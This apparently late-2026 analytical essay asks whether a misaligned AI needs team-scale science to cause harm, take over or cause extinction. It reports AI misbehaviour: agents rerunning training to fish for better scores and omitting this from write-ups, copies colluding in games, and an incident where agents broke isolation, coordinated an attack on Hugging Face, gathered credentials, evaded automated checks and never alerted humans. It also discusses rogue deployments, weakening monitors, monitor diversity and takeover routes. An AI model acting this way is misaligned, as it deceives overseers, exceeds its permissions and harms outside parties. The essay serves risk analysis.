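In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has already surpassed the scale of a research team. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on ten open problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to quantum complexity. The company's internal model found them all using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. It then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

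On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error spoiled one argument and two other papers that relied on it. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

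Larger results followed in November. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, grows as *n* to the power 2.25, and that no method can do better. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. Clark reports that a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by the third day of its run. The conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, had been open since 2008.

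AI reached the top of mathematics while it was still struggling to invent new training methods. Karnofsky had thought that AIs that couldn't do AI research would probably not reach human level in any research. AI research therefore did not work as the warning sign he expected, and someone who watched only that field would have noticed the progress in mathematics late.

Most of these theorems give nobody any power. Cryptography may be the exception, because a secret method for breaking common codes would be a weapon that an AI could produce by thinking alone. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which is supposed to withstand quantum computers. One paper contains a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat,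 cryptographers say* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that it doesn't break the current US standards, though the panel expected the attack to improve.

Failure also matters less in mathematics than in most other research. OpenAI's model could fail on more than 3,600 problems with little consequence, but someone who failed that many times in a secret weapons laboratory would use up a lot of material and give other people many chances to notice.

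### Results in laboratories and open-ended research

The record is much more mixed when an experiment decides whether an idea works. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) described laboratory tests of proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped design. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026). If designs bind independently at that rate, a biologist who can test 20 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, which is useful. But specialised biology models helped supply and select the designs, and binding is only an early step towards a useful product.

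*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of an idea to analysing the results.

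GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after a correction for slower training. It also seemed to copy techniques the model had already learned. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final write-up barely mentioned them.

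Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method without saying where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments failed. The models struggled to make a known idea work, which suggests that having good ideas is only part of the difficulty.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both studies. Two papers are a small sample, but Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it let agents run their own AI research.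 None produced a fundamentally new method, though the better models chose better experiments, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results better.

AI models are improving quickly at ordinary research work. Epoch AI grades models on its own tasks, such as planning research projects, by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% in October 2026. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), although none of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

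All these tests involve work that an AI can do at a computer, except that people tested the protein designs. The AI agents in *LabBench* were also weak at choosing the next laboratory experiment. A misaligned AI that wanted to develop a weapon in secret would need the skills that AI is currently worst at, and would have to use them without expert help.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

An AI that can't invent a training method can still greatly speed up the people who do. A small team from METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration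 to AI assistance.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it might not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

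Anthropic's own estimate, from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's models. If Claude had done its 26% instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, the work overall would have gone only about 35% faster. To double the pace, AI must also have sped up much of the work that people still led, unless the two estimates measure quite different things.

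These figures are consistent with the failed experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering, which is a large part of AI research, and people at Anthropic can supply the judgement the agents lack. An AI company can therefore work much faster even if its AI would still fail at doing research alone.

Companies disagree about how far AI has automated research, or at least define that automation differently. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 43% chance that the intern meets the original goal of an autonomous system. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating AI research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

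By November Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI and not more computing. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

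Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This is evidence against the view that a chip shortage would hold back AI research almost immediately. It is weaker evidence about later stages, when AI would need to supply the ideas as well as the engineering. A chip shortage would also matter more at a tenfold speed-up than at a doubling.

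The next stage may be hard to track. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Karnofsky picked AI research partly because it was easy to measure, and that advantage seems to be shrinking, especially for people outside AI companies.

### What this means for harm, takeover and extinction

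A misaligned AI wouldn't need to do science at the scale of a research team to cause large-scale harm. Existing weapons and known pathogens could kill millions of people, and the AI would mostly need access, materials and practical skill to use them. AI's poor performance in open-ended research therefore offers little protection against this outcome.

Whether an AI would need to do science at this scale before taking over depends on how people behave. If they keep giving AI control of companies, governments and armies, a patient AI could take over with technology that people built for their own purposes. If they keep that control and resist, an AI with almost no resources would have great difficulty winning with existing tools, and Karnofsky's argument becomes much stronger. The AI might still win by running a very large number of copies of itself, but new technology would be its most plausible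 advantage. That technology would most likely come from AI research, because companies are already paying for it.

Human extinction is the catastrophe most likely to require team-scale science, but an AI would need to do that science first only if it tried to kill everyone while people were still in control. Existing weapons would probably leave some survivors, and an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would need machines to replace human workers. Solving both problems seems to require new technology, or at least a huge amount of engineering. An AI that took over first could do this work later, using the world's laboratories and factories.

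### Why the lack of a catastrophe shows little

AI has been doing team-scale science in mathematics for at least several months, and no catastrophe has followed. This is consistent with the claim that AI must be able to do such science to cause a catastrophe, because a capability can be necessary without being sufficient. Only a catastrophe caused by an AI that couldn't do team-scale science would refute the claim, and none has happened.

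AI has had this ability in one field, mathematics, for months without disaster following. That is evidence against the view that brilliance at mathematics brings power more or less automatically. It fits the sceptics' view that an AI also needs access and resources.

The models that proved these theorems may have had no wish to do damage, or no chance to, so we can't conclude that today's AI would be harmless if it were misaligned and had the opportunity. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

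The period is also only months long. The patient AI that Karnofsky describes would have spent it proving theorems for its developers and waiting for them to give it more work.

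## Whether AIs would act together and whether other AIs would stop them

How capable a misaligned AI must be to cause catastrophe depends on who opposes it and whether its copies can work together. An AI that could overpower today's governments might fail against governments with equally good AIs of their own. A hundred copies that agreed on a plan might achieve more than a million that couldn't agree on one.

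### Takeover-capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to define how capable a misaligned AI would have to be to take over. In his original definition, an AI was takeover-capable if it would have a better than 25% chance of succeeding, supposing that it tried and that nobody else had powerful AI. It could succeed indirectly, by escaping and building a more powerful AI that took over on its behalf, or by helping its developers or a hostile government seize power.

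A commenter objected that too much depends on the assumption that nobody else has powerful AI. If one leading AI company were the only organisation that could ever have powerful AI, it would gain a huge advantage over the rest of the world as soon as it built better models. The company's chance of taking over, if it wanted to, might already be above 25%. Existing AI, which helps the company build those models, might then count as takeover-capable, although hardly anyone thinks it could take over the world.

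Greenblatt agreed that the definition was a problem and replaced it with the one introduced earlier, which describes a point when human institutions might no longer be able to prevent a takeover by acting within a few months. Warning the world does much less good at that point. The commenter asked what could stop China if no other country could build powerful AI, since China could make its own chips and put its data centres underground. Greenblatt replied that delaying a takeover would count as preventing it.

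Under the revised definition, the same model can be takeover-capable in one place and harmless in another. Suppose two companies run the same model. Engineers at the first can shut down every copy within an hour, while the second has put AI in charge of its security and no longer has engineers who understand the system. A government order to shut the model down would probably work at the first company and might fail at the second.

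The minimum capability an AI needs to undermine human control also changes over time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that this minimum will rise if safeguards improve, and that some progress in AI could help people oversee other AIs. The minimum would fall if people gave AI control of more weapons and infrastructure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that AI can add to an actor's existing money, expertise and access, but that whatever the actor still lacks matters just as much. A test of a model's skills therefore can't show by itself whether the model could take over.

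### Why coordination may be the main obstacle

Karnofsky assumed in his 2022 scenario that several hundred million AI copies would cooperate. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of coordination among AIs, especially those at different companies.

Large numbers of AI copies add little without coordination. If a million copies act separately, each faces all the difficulties of a lone attacker. To act together, they would have to find one another, agree on a plan and choose when to begin. A copy that proposed a revolt might be proposing it to a copy loyal to people, or to engineers running a test. That risk could keep every copy from starting a revolt, even if all of them were willing to join one.

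Copies of the same model tend to think alike, which gives them an unusual advantage in acting together. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who can't communicate can still coordinate by picking the most obvious option, such as meeting at a famous landmark. Copies should be especially good at this, because what is obvious to one is usually obvious to the others.

*More than Independent* (2026) tested whether copies of the same language model would collude in a quiz game. The copies were not told they were copies, and the rules forbade them to share answers. They could still share them on a wiki, but only if they guessed the same page titles. Across five models, the average rate of collusion rose from 17% in pairs to 56% in groups of 128.

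In groups of up to 16 copies, the collusion rate was about what the results for pairs predicted. In groups of 32 or more, it was higher than predicted because later copies followed what earlier ones had written. More capable models didn't consistently collude more. Collusion depended on which titles a model tended to choose and how often it posted, so a general test of ability would be a poor guide to this risk.

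Groups that mixed different models colluded less than the average of the single-model groups, because each model formed its own community. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that AIs from different companies would find it harder to cooperate, although the collusion here was passing quiz answers, which is far easier than organising a revolt.

Models from different companies also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play games against each other, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, even after its partner had betrayed it. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and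 then betrayed its partner in the tenth and last. An AI planning a takeover would have reason to doubt that it could rely on models like the last two.

### Whether rival companies' AIs would join in

Patel and Greenblatt debated whether AIs would act together in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel accepted that companies might train thousands of AIs to work as a team, but didn't see why billions of AIs from different model families would join a conspiracy. He argued that an AI trained to be loyal to its own firm has no obvious reason to support a general uprising.

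Greenblatt replied that AIs at different companies have partly shared origins, and that traits can persist in ways developers don't expect. Google DeepMind found that its models kept lamenting that they were failures. Its researchers traced this to data used early in training, but the trait remained after they removed every example that looked depressed. This shows how a hidden goal might survive from one generation of models to the next. It is weaker evidence that AIs from different companies would share a goal, because the trait seems to have appeared only in Google's models.

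Greenblatt also suggested that future AIs may keep their memories in a form people can't read. Companies might trade these memories or merge their operations to save money, which would let their AIs make plans in private.

His best argument is that far fewer AIs might need to cooperate. If the AIs that train a company's next model gave it their own goals, a possibility Karnofsky also raised, they wouldn't need to recruit millions of AIs with different goals.

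Karnofsky said that people would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and especially if the AIs were far more capable than people. Two AIs with incompatible goals can both gain from weakening human control, then fight each other over what they gained.

An AI that expects to lose a later fight with a rival AI has a reason to side with people. It might report its rival in return for more computing power or a promise that nobody will delete it. This would depend partly on whether AIs could trust people to keep such promises.

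### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents given one often looked for ways to cheat.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days before writing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

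Most of the agents apparently wanted to learn how OpenAI would score them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed an interest in how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

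The incident is strong evidence that copies can cooperate without anyone arranging it. OpenAI erased an earlier message channel on 6 July, and by 8 July agents were communicating again. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Several gave up their chance of passing a test so that others could learn from the result. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the main message board during the attack joined in.

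The agents didn't always cooperate well. Some overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began signing their messages. Another asked for objections to a risky step but waited only about 40 seconds for replies. A few had scruples. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

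None of the agents alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. This gives little reason to expect AIs to report one another unprompted. They might behave differently if they had clear instructions to report and an easy way to do so.

The incident is limited evidence about how AIs would cooperate. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so no rival company's AI was involved. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of their behaviour. The agents also faced the same obstacle, so the incident doesn't show whether copies with conflicting goals would work together.

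It also doesn't show that the agents wanted to rule anyone. Many collected passwords and tools that might be useful later, which is small-scale power-seeking, but they did so mostly to pass a test. They made little effort to hide from people, as opposed to automatic checks.

The agents' power was also limited. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Agents later compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, but the investigation didn't cover those events.

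The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Since copies of that model had taken part, they couldn't rule out that it gave them a misleading account.

Cotra is much more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where the incident feels to Cotra more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full takeover. The takeover would begin with a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run secretly on an AI company's computers. These agents could weaken the systems meant to detect them, recruit newer models, and eventually control the company's AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems. In August 2026, Cotra expected AI to be capable of a rogue deployment within about six months.

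One commenter listed seven ways a takeover might happen, including robots, nuclear weapons and superhuman persuasion, and doubted that most would be available so soon. Another pointed out that Cotra's forecast covers only the rogue deployment. The comparison is mainly about how willing agents are to misbehave, including how many cooperate and how ambitious their goals are. On those measures the incident was a big step. But the agents still had nothing like the weapons, money or political authority needed at the end of Cotra's route.

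### Other AIs on people's side

People would also have AIs to help them. Weaker models are usually cheaper to run than stronger ones, so when a new AI becomes the most capable yet, people will probably already be using a much larger number of slightly weaker AIs, some of which could watch for trouble. According to this balance-of-power argument, the new AI would be too heavily outnumbered to take over.

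For example, suppose there are 1,000 copies of a new AI, each of which gets as much done as 100 ordinary AIs. A million ordinary AIs oppose them:

1,000 × 100 = 100,000, against 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000

The defenders can do ten times as much work as the copies of the new AI. To equal them, each copy would have to do as much work as 1,000 ordinary AIs.

This calculation depends on many weak efforts adding up to a strong one. They roughly do when AIs search software for familiar kinds of flaws. But if only the new AI can understand a flaw, a million weaker AIs may all miss it. Similarly, a chess grandmaster can play ten mediocre opponents at once and beat them all. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that an agent with a decisive lead in intelligence and organisation could make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. The balance-of-power argument is therefore most convincing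 if AI improves gradually, so that the strongest AI is never far ahead of the AIs guarding against it.

In a modest version of the argument, Karnofsky says that not every company has to be careful, because having "90% of resources on the side of good" has usually been enough to win. If several responsible companies had AIs they could trust, he argues, those AIs could detect and counter the rogue ones.

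The most serious objection is that the defenders might have the same goals as the attackers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the future of AI, thinks a handful of companies might each run a million copies of one to three leading models. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said this would amount to about ten minds making almost every decision. If one of those models had a hidden goal, every copy would have it, including the copies guarding against a takeover.

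If misaligned AIs acted together, no single AI would have to be stronger than everyone else. People would lose if the AIs they couldn't trust were together stronger than people and the AIs they could trust. A million AIs acting as guards would give no protection if they all sided with the attacker, and adding a second group would help only if its AIs differed from the first in ways that kept them from doing the same.

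Even loyal defenders are less useful if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each AI monitor has a 1% chance of noticing a hidden step in a plot. If 500 monitors work independently, the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

In this example, a lack of variety among the 500 monitors lowers the chance of detection much more than having a few of them on the attacker's side. If the monitors are copies of ten different models, and copies of the same model notice exactly the same things, the chance falls to about 10%. If they are all copies of one model, it falls to 1%. If they are independent but 50 of them are secretly on the attacker's side, it is still about 99%.

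People also have to act on a warning. If each of the 500 monitors raised a false alarm 1% of the time, they would produce about five false alarms at every check, and people might overlook a real warning among them. Greenblatt raises a harder problem: an honest AI reports a conspiracy, but the people who investigate can't understand the evidence and might conclude that nothing is wrong. Or the warning might come so late that the only effective response would be to shut down huge numbers of chips at once, including those that hospitals and power companies rely on.

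### Whether attack or defence gains more

Even if people had trustworthy AIs to defend them, a misaligned AI might still have the easier task. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stresses that the same ability can serve both sides, as when attackers and defenders both use AI to find software flaws.

CSIS gives two examples of AI helping defenders. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. But if each patch in the competition repaired one flaw, seven flaws remained, and an attacker might need only one of them.

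Defenders also have advantages in software. They can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, test repairs safely, and disconnect a machine if they have to. As AI improves, they might remove flaws faster than attackers find new ones, at least in systems that somebody maintains.

Biology looks worse for defenders because an attacker might have to make a dangerous virus only once, while defenders would have to detect it, develop a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. AI could speed up vaccine design far more than manufacturing. Stopping the attacker earlier, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, would avoid much of this work.

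When people have good AIs on their side, taking and keeping control is harder for a misaligned AI than causing large-scale harm, because defenders get many more chances to stop it. The AI would have to protect its computers and hold its allies together for months or years, while the defenders might need to discover the plot only once. This advantage disappears if the guards are copies of the attackers, because more time then gives the plotters more opportunities to remove the remaining safeguards.

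## Killing everyone, taking control, and doing without people

Causing human extinction would require an AI to reach far more people than killing ten million would. It would have to reach all eight billion, including submarine crews, remote islanders and people hiding in shelters. It would also lose the workers who repair its power stations, whereas an AI could take control while leaving nearly everyone alive and at work.

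### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, says his team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

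The team then tried to prove itself wrong, using three dangers that people often think could end humanity: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count a disaster as extinction if it destroyed civilisation but left survivors.

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI that launched them all would cause a cataclysm but most likely not human extinction. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

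Disease worried the team more, although a pathogen would have to be extraordinarily deadly. If one infected everybody and killed 99.99% of them, the number of survivors would be:

8 billion × 0.01% = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of humanity to leave only 4,000 alive. The team still considered such a disease a plausible extinction threat. Its main doubt was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report, in which the researchers say they could neither show that such a disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

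Ordinary climate change would leave survivors, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify the team's hypothesis. The researchers were, however, unsure what AI would add. Somebody would have to make the gases on an industrial scale and hide the production from international monitors.

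The findings are less reassuring than the hypothesis. The team found two ways that a determined and very well-equipped attacker might kill everyone, though it found no way for this to happen by accident. It also noted that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small group of survivors might die out in the next natural disaster.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

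- the aim of killing everyone
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover its plans
- the ability to keep working without human support.

Persuasion and concealment are the only capabilities on this list that are mainly intellectual skills. A more intelligent AI might get control of machines more easily, but someone has to build them first.

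*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a similar standard of proof. Anyone who predicts extinction must explain why people would fail to stop the disaster and why no group anywhere would survive or adapt. Evidence that an AI could start a war or a pandemic supports only the first step of that argument.

### Ruling without killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on dangers to humanity's survival, replied that RAND had studied the wrong task. It argued that people who seize power seldom kill most of those they want to rule, and instead show their strength and break their opponents' ability to resist. The group's example is the Netherlands, which had 9 million people in 1940. It surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 7,800 of the country's inhabitants.

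The general point is right, so we can learn little about takeover from RAND's doubts about extinction. But the example makes conquest look too easy. The bombing worked because a large German army was already fighting inside the country and German aircraft could have destroyed other Dutch cities next. The small number of deaths in Rotterdam is almost no guide to how strong the Germans had to be. An AI would need an equally believable threat, and it would have to make every government give in, including those with nuclear weapons.

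German control also ended after five years because foreign armies defeated Germany. Nobody could rescue the whole world from outside, so an AI that did win everywhere would be much more secure.

The Observatory adds that an AI in control could bring about extinction later, by any method and as slowly as it liked. The history of the Netherlands supports this too. The occupiers went on to murder about 100,000 Jews from the country, roughly three-quarters of its Jewish population, using Dutch officials and population registers to find them. Control made mass killing far easier, but the occupiers relied heavily on human helpers, and an AI that meant to kill everyone would at some point have to continue without any.

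The group also objects that a superintelligence might use methods RAND's researchers never thought of. That is possible, for the same reasons that a chess player can't predict a stronger opponent's moves. The objection weakens any claim that extinction is impossible, but it doesn't show that an easier method exists.

Greenblatt has tried to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs did take over. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives his guess that extinction would follow about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is then:

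25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt calls these notes "pretty low-effort", so his figures mainly illustrate his reasoning. He attributes more than half of the extinction risk to industrial growth after the takeover. AIs that didn't care about people might use up the land, water and energy people need to survive. But sparing people would probably delay this growth by less than a year, so AIs with even a slight preference for keeping people alive might do so.

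According to Greenblatt, a less capable AI might kill more people during the takeover itself, because it would find it harder to secure power while its opponents were alive. A very capable AI could secure power without killing them, and might even benefit from sparing them, since killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a time.

Extinction as a side effect of industry doesn't fit RAND's first requirement, because the AI would not be aiming at it. Vermeer's team considered only attacks on a world that people still governed, where an attacker would have to work hard and deliberately to kill everyone. After a takeover, people might die because nobody could make the AI stop building. RAND's list therefore looks quite different for different outcomes:

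| Requirement | Large-scale harm | Takeover | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim of killing everyone | no | no | yes, unless extinction is a side effect of a takeover |
| Control of physical systems | one dangerous system may be enough | enough to defeat or deter resistance | enough to reach every survivor |
| Persuasion and concealment | until the attack begins | until people can no longer stop it | until people can no longer stop it |
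| Working without human support | no | no | yes, at least until the last people die |

### An AI that still needs workers

Ruling people still takes a great deal of power. Bales thinks radical disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and considers the arguments for expecting AI that powerful speculative. An AI with a modest goal, such as giving good advice about a share trade in the next minute, would need few resources and would have little reason to control a civilisation. Radical disempowerment is most plausible if the AI has goals that cover long periods and vast areas and is powerful enough to take nearly everything.

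An AI wouldn't have to get that strength from its intelligence, because people could hand over much of it themselves, as in the gradual scenarios. Bales's conclusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that a weak AI with little access could rule the world, but it does little to show that only a superintelligence could.

Bales also describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability in which an AI would have most reason to dominate people. A less capable AI would be too weak to control them, while a more capable one would gain little from doing so, because it would do every job better than they do and they would pose no threat to it. Bales isn't sure that the zone exists, since any AI strong enough to rule people might already be strong enough to ignore them. People might not be safe even if such an AI ignored them, because it would have one less reason not to harm them if their labour were worth nothing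 to it.

Even inside this zone, an AI might do better by paying people than by forcing them. Countries often get what they want from one another through trade, because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. An AI that used force would risk retaliation from people and any other AIs they had. If it instead became rich and hired workers, their daily lives might not get worse, though they could still lose their say in civilisation's future.

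Whether an AI needs human workers depends largely on whether machines can do their jobs. RAND's team required only that the AI keep working until the last people were dead, and a store of spare parts might be enough for that. The AI would need far more to keep running afterward.

### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* means AI systems, with their machines and factories, that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra introduced the term in January 2026 in an essay of the same name in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, partly because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed. It is much easier to picture what would happen to the world's computers if everybody died than to settle that argument.

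To stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace power stations, cables, buildings and chips. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits on the wafers, and build data centres and power stations to run the new chips. Over longer periods they would also have to find new materials and energy sources and protect themselves against events such as solar storms. Cotra expects all this to require science well beyond what people have achieved.

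AI systems might be able to do all the work they depend on and still need people. Suppose they could run and repair every power station, but people still did that work. If everyone died, the power might fail before the AIs had built enough robots to take over. Cotra doesn't expect the gap between having the ability and being self-sufficient to last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would hurry to automate as soon as they could.

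### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra divides the route to full automation into stages according to how much output an industry would lose if everyone in it stopped working.

Every major industry would still lose 100% of its output if no human could work in it. Tractors and combine harvesters do most of the work on a modern farm, and harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without such machines. But if no human could do any farm work, the machines would stand still and there would be no harvest.

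*Adequacy* is the point where AIs can first produce something on their own, however slowly and badly. At *parity*, removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. AIs have already reached supremacy in chess, since a person who plays alongside a strong program can only agree with its moves or replace them with worse ones.

In the table, people and machines working together produce 100 units. Apart from the row for farming, the figures are invented.

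| Stage | Machines without people | People without machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farming today | 0 | under 10 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 10 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it had already arrived. Parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy a year after that. The agents that did all the engineering on two research projects but made no progress on the main questions seem to be either just short of adequacy or just past it.

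Production would come later. Cotra expects that the AIs at the end of the research stages could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, automating production would mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. Adequacy in production corresponds roughly to barely self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on a fully automated army, and AI systems could easily take over the world.

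AI may become able to do research without people before anyone notices, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. Production may also stop depending on people without anyone noticing, because people will probably still be doing odd jobs in chip factories long after it becomes unclear whether they are needed.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist by early 2031 and is more likely than not by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss why their forecasts are so far apart.

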